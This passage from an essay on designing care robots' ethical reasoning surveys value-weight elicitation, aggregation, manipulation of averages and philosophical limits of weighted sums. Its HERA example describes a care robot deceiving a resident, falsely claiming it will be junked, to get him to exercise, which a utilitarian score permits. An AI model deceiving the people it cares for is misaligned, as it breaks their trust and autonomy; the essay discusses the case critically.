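*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives public opinion a smaller role. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with other patients. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie. The paper uses the public's weights only to break these ties.

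They first asked 100 people online which attributes a kidney policy ought to consider. Age was the most common answer, followed by behaviour that affects health and by general health. Another 289 people then compared all 28 pairs of eight invented patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94.0% of comparisons, and the 70-year-old with cancer who drank heavily won 6.4%. Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which is the logit model with each patient's score written as $p = e^{U}$:

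$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

The most popular type of patient received a score of 1 and the least popular a score of 0.003. In simulations of five years of matching, the exchange found kidneys for about 62% of patients with or without these scores. When it used the scores, it matched the most popular type of patient nearly twice as often as the least popular. The scores mainly affected patients who were hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type.

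Noothigattu and colleagues criticise the use of these scores as weights. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the formula makes the young patient's score nine times the old patient's. This doesn't mean saving her is nine times as valuable, because nearly everyone may think she has only a slightly better claim. Used as weights, the scores would favour saving one patient of the most popular type over 300 of the least popular.

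Freedman and colleagues anticipated this problem, which is partly why they didn't let the scores reduce the number of transplants. They also replaced the scores with weights that ran from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, and the algorithm matched almost the same proportion of each type. The order was therefore nearly all that mattered for breaking ties. A care robot can't rely on this result, because the sizes of its weights determine how much of one value it will give up for another.

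### Do people keep to their answers?

Researchers usually ask each person only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people and then another 82 to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices. Six pairs of patients, three with an obvious answer and three controversial, appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered.

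In the second study, participants gave their usual answer to the obvious pairs at least 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they gave a different answer 12% to 14% of the time. One controversial pair compared a patient who would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years for a kidney with a patient who would gain 20 years and had waited seven. Few of these changes seem to have been mistakes, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change one less than 2% of the time. Their answers were less stable on pairs they found difficult.

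Under the logit model, someone with fixed weights can still choose inconsistently. If the difference in utility between two patients is about 1.8, for example, they will choose the same patient 86% of the time. But when Boerstler and colleagues fitted models to separate sessions, the models made significantly different predictions, which suggests that some people's weights had also changed. This is a problem because a robot needs precise weights for difficult choices, though almost any reasonable weights would settle the obvious ones.

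Unstable answers are probably a bigger problem for a robot that follows one person than for one that follows the public. Boerstler and colleagues measured how stable individuals' answers were, not the group's, and random changes in a large group may cancel out. A care home that wants to use a resident's own weights should therefore ask her on several days. If her answers vary, the robot could treat the weights as uncertain and ask her what to do when the scores of possible actions are close.

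*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) used interviews to study how people reach these decisions. Participants first said which features of a patient should matter. They then compared two patients who differed on only two of these features, one favouring each patient, and explained their reasoning. Two more difficult comparisons were the same for everyone.

People's explanations can reveal rules that their choices might hide. Suppose a resident says that the robot should report a missed dose of insulin and nothing else. A logit model fitted to her choices would represent this rule as a weight on safety. The robot might then break her rule, either by reporting her for missing several less important medicines at once or by failing to report missed insulin because the loss of dignity was unusually large.

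### From people's weights to a robot's behaviour

Collecting weights achieves little if the robot doesn't follow them. The vision-language models that Han and colleagues tested chose correctly 65% to 80% of the time when told to prioritise a value they already preferred. When the instruction went against their preference, they did no better than chance on average, and only a little better than chance when they could correctly identify which value an action served. After Han and colleagues trained one small model on such scenes, its accuracy on instructions that went against its preference rose from 18% to 78%. But the scenes were synthetic, so the training data don't include any resident's own views.

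*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* tests whether language models reflect the preferences of different countries. It gave four models from 2024 and early 2025 nine scenarios in which a robot must choose whom to help first. The scenarios were set in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico and written in the local language, and the models made 57,600 decisions in total. The audit then ranked the countries by the strength of each preference in these decisions and compared the rankings with those in the Moral Machine data. In that data, people in all four countries tended to save the larger group, but this preference was much stronger in the United States than in Japan.

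The overall result was 0.086, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The best model, Mistral Large, scored 0.315. Telling the models which country they were in made no difference overall, but adding examples of that country's tendencies raised the overall result to 0.319. The models' choices also differed. In American scenarios about social status, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person about 3% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite about 90% of the time, so a patient's treatment could depend on which model the manufacturer had bought. Newer models may do better. Views from 2016 and 2017 on fatal car crashes are also probably a poor guide to therapy sessions, and the audit uses them to describe each country, not to set a standard for robots.

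People can also use the same word for different values. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, showed videos of four kinds of care robot to 152 healthcare workers in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Both groups rated the robots positively, and most differences between the groups were small. But when they wrote about fairness, the Mexican and Chilean participants mostly meant whether hospitals and patients could afford the robots, while the Americans mostly meant whether biased algorithms would discriminate between patients.

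If both groups gave fairness a weight of 0.2, that wouldn't show that they agreed. The Mexican and Chilean weight would be for affordability, which a robot can't change by choosing Remind over Report, so it wouldn't affect that choice. Researchers need to describe what each value means before they compare or average people's weights, just as swing weighting describes the range of each score.

### A robot that adds up ranks

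Reichert and colleagues avoid estimation by asking users directly. In their example, a service robot is taking Alice, who has a small child with her and urgently needs a toilet, to the bathroom. Bob, an elderly man, interrupts and asks for the pharmacy. Both have already used an app to rank six considerations from 1 to 5, where 5 gives the most precedence. The robot adds the ranks of the considerations that apply to each request:

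$$E_u(r) = \sum_{d \in D(r)} \text{rank}_u(d)$$

Here $D(r)$ is the set of considerations that apply to the person making request $r$, and $u$ is the user whose ranks the robot is using.

| | Alice's ranks | Bob's ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Small child | 4 | 5 |
| Urgency | 3 | 3 |
| Old age | 2 | 4 |
| Alice's request: child and urgency | **7** | **8** |
| Bob's request: old age | 2 | 4 |

The robot judges each user's request by the other user's ranks. It starts with Bob's request, which scores 2 on Alice's ranks against 7 for her own, so it rejects the request on her behalf. It then judges Alice's request by Bob's ranks, considering one fact at a time to limit how much private information it uses. If it starts with the child, Alice's request scores 5 against Bob's 4, so the robot accepts it on his behalf and continues to the bathroom. If neither side accepts, the robot uses a default rule,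 such as first come, first served.

This procedure assumes that each person's own ranks can be added. It doesn't need to assume that a point means the same to Alice and Bob, because it never adds their points together. On Alice's ranks, someone with a health condition scores 5, while someone who is in a hurry and anxious in crowds scores 3 + 3 = 6 and goes first, although Alice never said that two considerations of middling importance outweigh her most important one. Her ranks give only an order, but adding them treats them as amounts. If the app used 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead of 1 to 5, the order would be the same, but the person with the health condition would win by 16 to 8. Alice's request would still beat Bob's with either set of numbers, so the choice of numbers matters only in some cases.

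Adding ranks also favours people who fit more descriptions. An older man with a bad heart who walks with a frame may count as elderly, disabled and unwell, and the robot would add three ranks even though they partly reflect the same problem.

Reichert and colleagues tested the system on ten fictional users. In all 90 cases, the robot's decision matched the one they had worked out by hand from the users' profiles. This shows that the program follows the rules correctly, but not that real users would find the results fair. The researchers also do not settle how to handle more than two people, such as when several newcomers agree that one of them should go first and the person already being served disagrees.

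### Who is left out

None of these methods gathers input from everyone the robot affects. Reichert and colleagues' robot serves registered customers, so it has no ranks from a passer-by who needs help. Freedman and colleagues' participants were 37 on average, and none was over 70. They strongly preferred giving kidneys to 30-year-olds rather than to 70-year-olds. Londoño and colleagues surveyed healthcare workers but no patients. Many of these workers worried that children and psychiatric patients might not understand what a robot was and find it frightening, which would also make these patients difficult to survey.

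A resident with dementia may be unable to answer questions about weights, so her daughter would most likely answer for her. The daughter's own wellbeing is already part of the score. If she also sets her mother's weights, and puts most of the weight on safety because she is worried, her worry affects the result twice. A care home could reduce this problem by asking the daughter what her mother used to say about risk and privacy, and by having someone without a stake check the answers.

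A robot's score can include the interests of people who have no vote on the weights, such as a baby who has never expressed a view. Someone else must then decide how much the baby's comfort matters compared with its safety. In such cases, the view that only affected people may set the weights can't be followed strictly, and it needs a rule about who may set them on another person's behalf.

### Who gains by exaggerating

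People who know how a robot combines their answers can also misreport them. Suppose Bob has reached the robot first and Alice interrupts. If he ranks honestly, her child outweighs his age and he loses the robot. If he instead ranks old age 5 and everything else 1, her request scores 2 against his 5, so his side rejects it and he keeps his place under the default rule. Reichert and colleagues have the robot check some claims about circumstances, for example by scanning a boarding pass, but it cannot check whether Bob really thinks old age matters that much. The paper assumes that users cooperate, and leaves strategic behaviour for later work.

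Voters can also manipulate an average by exaggerating. Imagine that 60% of voters would put 0.3 of the resident's weight on autonomy and dignity together, and 40% would put 0.7, with the weight inside each pair of values split equally. If everyone answers honestly, the average is 0.46. At that weight, Remind scores 6, Report 5.74 and Log 5.53, so the robot reminds her. This is a compromise, since the larger group prefers Report and the smaller group prefers Log. If the larger group claims 0 and the smaller group responds by claiming 1, the average falls to 0.4, and Report, the larger group's first choice, wins with 6.1.

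Feffer and colleagues prove a more general result about the averaging that Noothigattu and colleagues proposed. They consider a majority and a minority, each with uniform preferences, who may report any weights they like. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average exactly what the majority wants. A stable outcome, in which neither group can gain by changing its report, does not always exist. When one does, the majority wins every dispute.

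A designer could instead use the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. With a single weight to choose, voters can't gain by exaggerating, because moving an answer further out on the same side doesn't change the median. But the median in the example is 0.3, so the majority gets Report even when everyone is honest. The designer could also pick one voter at random and use that person's weights. Voters then do best by answering honestly, and each group's chance of winning is proportional to its size, but the robot's treatment of the resident depends on a lottery.

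### Averaging people who disagree

Suppose now that everyone is honest and that the two groups are equal in size. The table shows the resident's totals.

| Weight on autonomy and dignity together | Report | Remind | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (half the public) | **6.7** | 6 | 4.65 |
| 0.7 (the other half) | 4.3 | 6 | **6.85** |
| 0.5 (the average) | 5.5 | **6** | 5.75 |

The average selects Remind, which neither half ranks first. This may still be fair, because Remind scores only 0.7 points below the first half's favourite by that half's own scores, and 0.85 below the second half's favourite by theirs. Choosing either half's favourite would leave the other half more than 2 points below its own. If both halves treat their totals as expected utilities, they should also prefer Remind to a coin toss between their favourites, because the toss is worth about 5.7 to the first half and 5.6 to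 the second.

Averaging the weights never selects a compromise that both halves would rather replace with a coin toss. The average weights give each action the average of the two halves' totals. If both halves preferred a toss between Report and Log to Remind, the average total for Report and Log would be higher than the total for Remind, so at least one of those two actions would beat Remind.

The case against the compromise depends on why the two halves disagree. If there is one correct weight and people make random errors about it, the average is a sensible estimate. But two groups at 0.3 and 0.7 with nobody in between look more like people with different convictions, and if either group is right, the average is wrong. Those who favour Report may think a second reminder leaves a sick woman's safety to chance, and those who favour Log may think it nags an adult who has already decided,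 so choosing Remind would address neither concern.

An average can also give a minority less influence than its size suggests. In Feffer and colleagues' model, the share of disputes that an honest minority wins is

$$\frac{\delta}{\varphi}, \qquad \tan\delta = \frac{\alpha \sin\varphi}{(1-\alpha) + \alpha\cos\varphi}$$

where $\alpha$ is the minority's share of the population and $\varphi$ is the angle between the groups' weights, drawn as arrows. If the groups disagree about half of all possible pairs of cases ($\varphi = 90°$), a minority of 30% wins about 26% of the disputes. If they disagree about five pairs in six ($\varphi = 150°$), it wins only about 13%. A minority therefore loses most influence when its views differ most from everyone else's. Feffer and colleagues would like people to deliberate instead of relying on a formula to settle such disagreements.

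It also matters who belongs to each half. If residents favour Log while relatives and taxpayers favour Report, the average makes robots remind people who would rather be left alone. If affected people should set the weights because they bear the consequences, there is reason to reject this result, even though everyone had an equal vote. Public opinion seems better suited to choices that must be the same for everyone, such as how a car treats pedestrians or how a hospital robot decides whom to help first. A robot in one resident's room can use her own weights, and a care home could use other people's views to set a default for residents who don't want to choose.

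## The case for values that may not be traded

A weighted sum allows a large enough gain in one value to make up for any loss in another, whoever sets the weights. Critics think some losses can't be made up for in this way, so better weights wouldn't fix the problem.

Suppose a care robot can stream a resident's bath to her relatives. Streaming would cost her 5 points, and each relative would gain 0.1 from seeing that she is well. If everyone has the same stakeholder weight, 50 relatives balance her loss and 51 outweigh it. If her weight is $w$ times each relative's and there are $n$ relatives, the robot streams the bath when

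$$0.1\,n > 5w, \quad \text{or} \quad n > 50w$$

A weight of 10 therefore protects her from up to 500 relatives, but not from 501. Giving the relatives a weight of zero would protect her from any number of them, but the robot would also ignore their pleasure in a video call that she was happy to make.

### Gains that go to someone else

People often accept a loss for a larger gain, as when they visit the dentist. Rawls objected that utilitarianism extends this way of choosing from one person to a whole society, and so "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". The dentist's patient later benefits from her own pain, but the resident gets nothing from her relatives' relief. Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended strong individual rights, made a similar point about people sacrificed for others.

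In *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, Chappell and Meissner (2023) reply that the people who would benefit are separate individuals too, each with only one life. They quote Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who point out that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts imposing a loss on one person to benefit another. The tax example shows that a loss can be justified without compensating the person who bears it, but not that enough small gains can justify any loss, so someone can consistently support income tax and oppose filming the resident.

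A related worry is that adding up welfare treats people as interchangeable. Chappell and Meissner imagine someone who has enough antivenom for only one of two poison victims and is as indifferent as if choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. They agree that her attitude is mistaken but deny that utilitarians must share it. An art lover might smother a fire with one painting to save five others and still mourn the one she destroyed. Similarly, a utilitarian can care about each person separately and regret a loss that a larger gain outweighs. A designer could reflect this by having the robot record who lost out. Staff could then try to make amends, but the resident's relatives would still have watched her bath.

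### Rights as limits on action

Nozick thought that rights limit what people may do in pursuit of their goals. A Pomona College course page on his work gives the example of a sheriff who can execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that would kill ten. A weighted score favors the execution however heavily it weights rights. If each killing of an innocent person subtracts $M$ points, the execution loses $M$ points and the riot loses $10M$. A care robot would face the same problem if locking one resident in their room would stop staff from locking in two others.

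A designer could penalise only violations the robot itself commits. Locking in the third resident would then carry a penalty of $M$, and doing nothing would carry none. But the robot would still lock in one resident today if it predicted it would otherwise lock in two tomorrow. A constraint against locking people in would rule out today's action whatever the robot predicted.

Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* gives another reason to doubt that a weight can protect a right. It imagines a company that gives false testimony against a manager accused of fraud, so that her imprisonment will satisfy the media and raise the share price. If ten thousand people each gain a point, violating her autonomy must score −10,001 to prevent this, but if only one person gains, −2 is enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why her autonomy should be worth more because more people would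 profit from violating it. They aim this argument at the Andersons' system, but it applies better to a weighted score, because the Andersons' system doesn't add up duties.

Utilitarians can reply that the ten people in the riot are innocent too, and that a town whose sheriff executes innocent people would soon lose trust in the law. They may therefore support a firm rule against such executions because of its consequences. Likewise, a utilitarian who distrusts a robot's predictions and a follower of Nozick could both program the same constraint into the robot, though only the utilitarian would remove it if the predictions became good enough.

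Nozick also imagined a "utility monster", which gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose (Essential Scholars, 2022). Suppose one resident gains 10 points from an hour of the robot's attention, while the nine others would gain 1 point each if the robot spent the hour with them. A robot that maximises the sum gives that resident the hour, and every later hour too if his gains stay the same.

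A utilitarian can reply that real people aren't like this. The resident would probably get less from his tenth hour than from his first, so at some point the robot would score higher by helping someone else. A scale that stops at 10 also limits how much he can gain. But stakeholder weights can cause the same problem with ordinary people. If a care home gives a wealthy client a weight of 20 and everyone else a weight of 1, a one-point gain for him outweighs a one-point loss for each of 19 others.

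### Many small benefits against one serious harm

The best-known case of this kind comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. His hand is mashed and he is receiving extremely painful shocks, but rescuing him means turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and the match won't be over for an hour. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him now, however many people are watching. Bertram (2006) quoted the case in *Philosophers and the World Cup* during that year's tournament and doubted, perhaps jokingly, that most people would agree.

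Scanlon's contractualism says that an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, people can object to a principle only on their own behalf, and the theory compares their objections one by one. The resident can object that she would lose 5 points from streaming. No relative can object to missing out on more than 0.1, so adding relatives makes no difference.

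A simple version of this for a robot is to choose the action that makes the largest individual complaint as small as possible. A person's complaint about an action is how far her total falls below her best available total. In the medication example, the largest complaint is 0.5 for Report, 4 for Remind and 7 for Log, so the robot chooses Report. The resident's complaint about Report is small because the robot has already counted her gains in wellbeing and safety against her losses of autonomy and dignity. Comparing people one by one protects them from being outnumbered, but it doesn't stop the robot from trading one of the resident's values for another.

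The method also has trouble when the number of people affected seems to matter. Suppose a lifeguard can save either five swimmers stranded on one rock or one swimmer on another. All six have the same objection to being left to drown, so one-by-one comparison seems to recommend a coin toss. Some contractualists answer that the lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and that the remaining four break the tie. This doesn't help if the harms are slightly unequal. A robot following the method would impose a loss of 4.9 points on each of fifty residents rather than a loss of 5 points on one. Zhang (2024) reports in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that Scanlon himself later wrote that he was under no illusion that he had solved the problem of adding up claims.

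Chappell and Meissner argue that people can't grasp very large numbers, so their intuitions about millions of football fans are unreliable. This is a reasonable doubt about Jones's case, but it applies less to a case with 51 relatives, because most people can imagine that many.

They also use an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit against ignoring small benefits. Suppose we ought to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each. If a community of just over a million people made this choice once for each person, everyone would gain one year, whereas choosing the minutes each time would have given everyone about two.

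The same can happen with the bath. Suppose 101 residents take turns to appear on camera, and the other 100 gain 0.1 points each time. Each resident loses 5 points once and gains 10 in total from watching the others, so a ban leaves everyone 5 points worse off. But these residents could all consent, and each is compensated for her loss, whereas the relatives in the original case never appear on camera. Chappell and Meissner argue that the value of each choice doesn't depend on the others, so if the small benefits outweigh the loss on average over many choices, they also outweigh it in a single choice. Someone who thinks compensation matters can accept this arithmetic and still deny that the total value settles what the robot should do.

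Parfit's prioritarian explanation for the intuition about Jones is that Jones is much worse off than the viewers, so helping him counts for more, although we should still add up everyone's benefits. This gives a better answer than one-by-one comparison when we must choose between giving a million children with cancer five more years each and giving one adult fifty more years. But it doesn't explain the resident's objection to streaming. If her relatives were housebound, lonely and worse off than she is, their gains would count for more than hers and fewer relatives would be enough to outweigh her, yet her objection doesn't seem any weaker in that case.

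The effects of a general policy may matter more than the effects of one bath. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, argues that people can object to a principle because of what it would be like to live under it. For example, if everyone had to give up an organ whenever someone else would benefit more from it, nobody could count on keeping an organ they received. A policy of streaming baths whenever enough relatives want it would leave every resident unsure of her privacy. A utilitarian can include this worry in the sum, which makes streaming less likely but does not rule it out. If 40 other residents each lose 0.2 points from the worry, the total loss rises to 13, and it takes 131 relatives to outweigh it.

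### Why dignity might have no exchange rate

Immanuel Kant argued that anything with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, but that people have a dignity nothing can replace. On this view, the resident's dignity is something to respect rather than maximize, so some ways of treating her are unacceptable even when they would bring about something good.

How a loss comes about can also matter, apart from its size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that distributes burdens by race with one that distributes the same burdens at random. People can reject the first because it fails to respect them, even if their burden is no larger than someone else's under the second. A robot that always served residents of one race last would make them wait no longer than the losers of a fair lottery. A designer could lower the score of actions that violate dignity, but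 the robot would still serve those residents last if small gains to enough other residents added up to more than the deduction.

Some choices don't seem to fit any score. Suppose the resident can't say whether she would rather have a robot wash her, which is more private, or a nurse, who is better company. If the two options were equally good, making the room slightly warmer for the robot's wash would make the robot the better choice. If she still can't choose after that change, the options weren't equal, and neither was better. Two numbers can't represent this, because they are either equal or one is larger. A utilitarian can reply that one option is better and she just doesn't know which, as she might be unsure which of two suitcases is heavier.

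Utilitarians can also point out that people often trade dignity for other things, as when they wear a hospital gown to have an operation. Comparing the two doesn't make dignity replaceable, any more than it did the paintings. The patient also makes this trade in her own life and can refuse it, so it doesn't give anyone else permission to make it for her. The trade doesn't show that dignity has a fixed rate of exchange, either. Scanlon holds that balancing reasons means deciding whether certain facts are a sufficient reason in light of the others, not comparing quantities. A nurse may think that a gown is acceptable for an operation but not for lunch without assigning points to either. This plausibly describes how she judges, but it gives a programmer less to work with than a number would.

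### Removing actions before scoring them

A robot can protect a value by excluding certain actions before it scores the rest. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a software library that checks actions against several ethical principles. In one of their cases, a care robot tries to get Mr Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will be junked if it fails. They score his false belief −1, good health 5 and poor health −5. Lying therefore totals 4 and not lying −5, so the utilitarian principle permits only the lie.

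The library also includes the principle of double effect, which permits an action if it meets five conditions:

1. The action is not bad in itself.
2. The agent doesn't intend any harm.
3. The agent intends something good.
4. The harm is not a means to the good.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones.

The lie fails the fourth condition, because Mr Smith exercises only as a result of his false belief. HERA applies its principles side by side, and a robot can hesitate or ask a person when the principles conflict. A designer could instead use double effect as a constraint and score only the actions that satisfy it, so that no improvement in Mr Smith's health would justify the lie.

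Whether this would protect the resident in the bath depends on how the designer describes the harm. If the harm is her distress, it is a side effect, because the relatives would be just as reassured if she didn't mind. The fifth condition is a sum, so the robot may stream the bath if there are 51 relatives. If the harm is that people see her naked, it is the means by which the relatives learn that she is well, and the principle forbids streaming. HERA's definition of a cause can also produce surprising results. Suppose a crew can save three passengers by throwing a fourth off a sinking boat. The principle permits this because he would have drowned anyway, so under HERA's definition throwing him overboard doesn't cause his death.

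Hooker and Kim also compare actions by utility only after applying two other tests. An action passes their generalisation test if the person's reasons for it would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Someone who steals a watch because she wants it and can get away with it fails the test, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did this. An action fails their autonomy test if it interferes with other people's plans without their informed consent, provided those plans are ethical and compatible with one another.

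They apply these tests to a patient who refuses medicine that would make her more comfortable. In their view, notifying a supervisor doesn't by itself violate her autonomy. She may prefer that the supervisor not know, but they don't count a preference as a plan of action. If notification would take away privileges she planned to use, she must have given informed consent beforehand. Report would therefore usually pass the tests and win with a score of 6.2. If it would take away such privileges and she hadn't consented, the robot would exclude it and choose Remind, which scores 5.8.

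The autonomy test also depends on how someone describes a person's plans, as *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* acknowledges in the case of coercion. Streaming the resident's bath interferes with her plan if she plans to bathe in private, but it may not if her plan is only to bathe, even if she would hate to be watched. A specific rule against streaming anyone's bath without their consent would protect her more reliably than either general test. The care home would still have to decide whether to allow exceptions, such as letting a nurse look through the camera after a fall.

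### Putting people or values in order

Another option is lexical priority, where the robot considers a second person or value only to choose between actions that are equally good for the first. Dennis and colleagues used it in their verified version of the 2014 consequence engine. Their program gives each outcome a severity, such as 4 for a collision or 10 for falling into a hole, and adds up the severities for all humans. It keeps the actions with the lowest total, then does the same for robots:

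$$A_1 = \arg\min_{a \in A} H(a), \qquad A_2 = \arg\min_{a \in A_1} R(a)$$

Here $A$ is the set of available actions, $H(a)$ and $R(a)$ are the total severities for humans and robots, and "arg min" means the actions with the lowest total. The robot takes the action in $A_2$ that brings it closest to its goal.

No benefit to a robot can justify extra harm to a human, but the program still adds up harms to different humans. Three collisions have a total severity of 12 and one fall has a severity of 10, so the robot would let one person fall into the hole to spare three others a collision. Changing the severities could prevent this for three people, but as long as a collision has any positive severity, enough collisions would outweigh a fall.

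Dennis and colleagues tested the program in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two humans who might walk towards it. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, but they couldn't prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. They did prove that a human never fell in if the robot detected the danger and had a safe path to the human.

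*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, describes a later robot that applies Asimov's laws in strict order. The robot predicts quantities such as how far it and the human will be from danger, but doesn't combine them into one number, because Bremner and colleagues found that a single number made the robot's decisions harder to understand and verify.

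Dennis and colleagues noted that large enough weights in the 2014 engine can imitate lexical priority. This works only if differences in severity have a minimum size, such as the 1 point between whole-number severities. When severities depend on probabilities, the difference for humans can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed weight is large enough.

Lexical priority is hardest to defend when actions differ only slightly on the higher-ranked value. Suppose the resident misses a vitamin tablet, and Report scores a millionth of a point higher than Log on safety. If safety has lexical priority over autonomy, the robot reports her, even though Report scores 2 for autonomy and Log scores 9. Autonomy would matter only if two actions had exactly the same safety score, which would almost never happen with realistic predictions.

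An obvious solution is to treat small differences in safety as ties, but this can leave the robot without a best action. Suppose it ignores differences of up to 0.5:

| | Safety | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 9.0 | 2 |
| Remind | 8.6 | 6 |
| Log | 8.2 | 9 |

Remind ties with Report on safety and scores higher on autonomy, so it beats Report. Log beats Remind in the same way. But Report beats Log because it is 0.8 points safer, so each of the three actions loses to one of the others.

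A fixed threshold avoids the circularity. The robot could exclude every action below a certain safety score and choose the remaining action with the most autonomy. It chooses Log with a threshold of 8, Remind with 8.5, and Report with 9. The designer then has to justify the threshold, which is no easier than justifying a weight.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* handles risk without a numerical threshold. In its example, a driver must brake to avoid killing or seriously injuring a pedestrian, but another car is following closely behind. The driver can rationally believe that braking won't cause a crash, even if a crash is likely, but can't rationally believe that not braking will leave the pedestrian unharmed. Only braking therefore passes the autonomy test. This seems right for the example, but the test treats small and large crash risks alike as long as avoiding the crash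 remains possible.

### Protecting whoever is worst off

Maximin, the rule that Rawls favoured, chooses the action with the best worst result. It never adds people's scores together, but what it recommends in the medication example depends on which scores the robot compares:

| | Report | Remind | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of the resident's and daughter's totals | **5.5** | 5 | 2 |
| Lowest of the resident's four values | 2 | **6** | 3 |
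| Lowest of the resident's four values and the daughter's wellbeing | 2 | **5** | 2 |

Maximin selects Report when applied across people, but Remind when applied across the resident's values, because Remind is the only action that gives none of those values a low score. A robot designed to protect each person would therefore act differently from one designed to protect each value.

Maximin doesn't always protect the person who suffers the largest loss, either. Suppose streaming the bath would lower the resident's wellbeing from 10 to 5 and raise one relative's from 4 to 4.1. The relative is worse off than the resident either way, so a robot following maximin streams the bath. Comparing complaints one by one would forbid it, since she would lose 5 points and he would gain only 0.1. Chappell and Meissner give a more extreme example, in which maximin requires giving the most miserable person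 on Earth a lollipop rather than preventing a nuclear war that wouldn't affect that person.

### Thresholds and a carer's judgement

Ramanayake and Nallur's care robot combines scores with rules, thresholds and examples. Its rules require it to obey the resident, and to report her if she acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take her medicine. A care practitioner with more than ten years' experience has also judged a collection of cases, and the robot consults the three most similar to the current one. If the rules and the practitioner's judgements conflict, the robot's "character" settings help determine what it may do.

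One setting, $C$, represents how much the robot values autonomy. If the practitioner objects on grounds of autonomy to an action that the rules allow, the robot excludes it when its autonomy score is below

$$\frac{C - 10}{10}$$

Reporting the resident scores −0.7, so this threshold excludes it if $C$ is 4 but not if $C$ is 3. A gain in wellbeing can't offset a score below the threshold, as it could offset a low score in a weighted sum. But someone still has to choose $C$ and decide that reporting scores −0.7. The robot has a separate threshold for risk.

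Ramanayake and Nallur simulated four robots with different settings in six versions of the dilemma. When the medicine was insulin, all four reported the resident promptly. When she missed a painkiller for the first time, two robots sent more reminders and then logged the missed dose, one kept reminding her, and the robot that put wellbeing first eventually reported her.

Two ethicists then rated each robot's behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Their 48 ratings averaged 4.1. The only rating below 3 was a 2, given to a robot with moderate settings that kept reminding a resident who had already missed two doses of a painkiller.

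Ramanayake and Nallur asked the ethicists to consider each robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion. The ratings therefore partly measure whether a robot acted consistently with its settings. After the first missed painkiller, the robot that reported the resident received a 4 and a 3, while the moderate robot that logged the missed dose received two 4s. One ethicist gave only 3s to two robots that valued autonomy highly when they reported repeated missed doses of blood pressure medicine, because the ethicist expected such robots to overrule the practitioner. A care home could use these results to check that the settings work as intended, but not to decide which settings are right for its residents.

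## Can one person's wellbeing be measured against another's?

A weighted sum requires comparing the resident's wellbeing with her daughter's, and so do most rival methods. Comparing complaints one by one requires judging whose complaint is larger, and maximin requires identifying who is worse off. Even Bentham had doubts about such comparisons. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) quotes his remark about adding up different people's happiness that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears".

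The best-known sceptic is the economist Lionel Robbins, who argued in the 1930s that science can't establish these comparisons. An economist can observe that the resident prefers a reminder and her daughter prefers a report, but not whether the daughter's relief would be greater than the resident's annoyance, because nobody can feel both. Robbins told a story about an official in India who explained Bentham's theory to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this view, but couldn't see how to disprove it scientifically.

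Robbins was willing to compare people's wellbeing by treating them as equally capable of satisfaction, provided that economists admitted this was an ethical assumption. His 1938 article, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, reprinted 1997), describes the practical implications of the dispute over such comparisons as "very slender". Mises Wire, a libertarian site, points out that the article doesn't call comparisons meaningless.

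### What a sum needs

Whether Robbins's doubt matters for a robot depends on what its numbers have to establish. A utility scale is ordinal if only the order of the numbers carries information. It is cardinal if the relative sizes of the gaps between one person's own numbers carry information too, as with von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Two people's scales are unit-comparable if a gap on one also has a definite size on the other. The daughter scores Report, Remind and Log at 9, 5 and 2. On each kind of scale, a designer could replace these numbers with others that carry the same information:

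| Kind of scale | Equally good numbers for the daughter | The robot's choice with the new numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | 9, 8 and 2 | Remind |
| Cardinal | 4.5, 2.5 and 1 | Report and Remind tie |
| Unit-comparable | 10, 6 and 3 | Report |

A sum therefore needs unit-comparable scores, because otherwise an arbitrary choice of scale can change which action the robot chooses. The scores don't need a common zero, because adding a point to all the daughter's scores adds 0.2 to every total and doesn't change their order.

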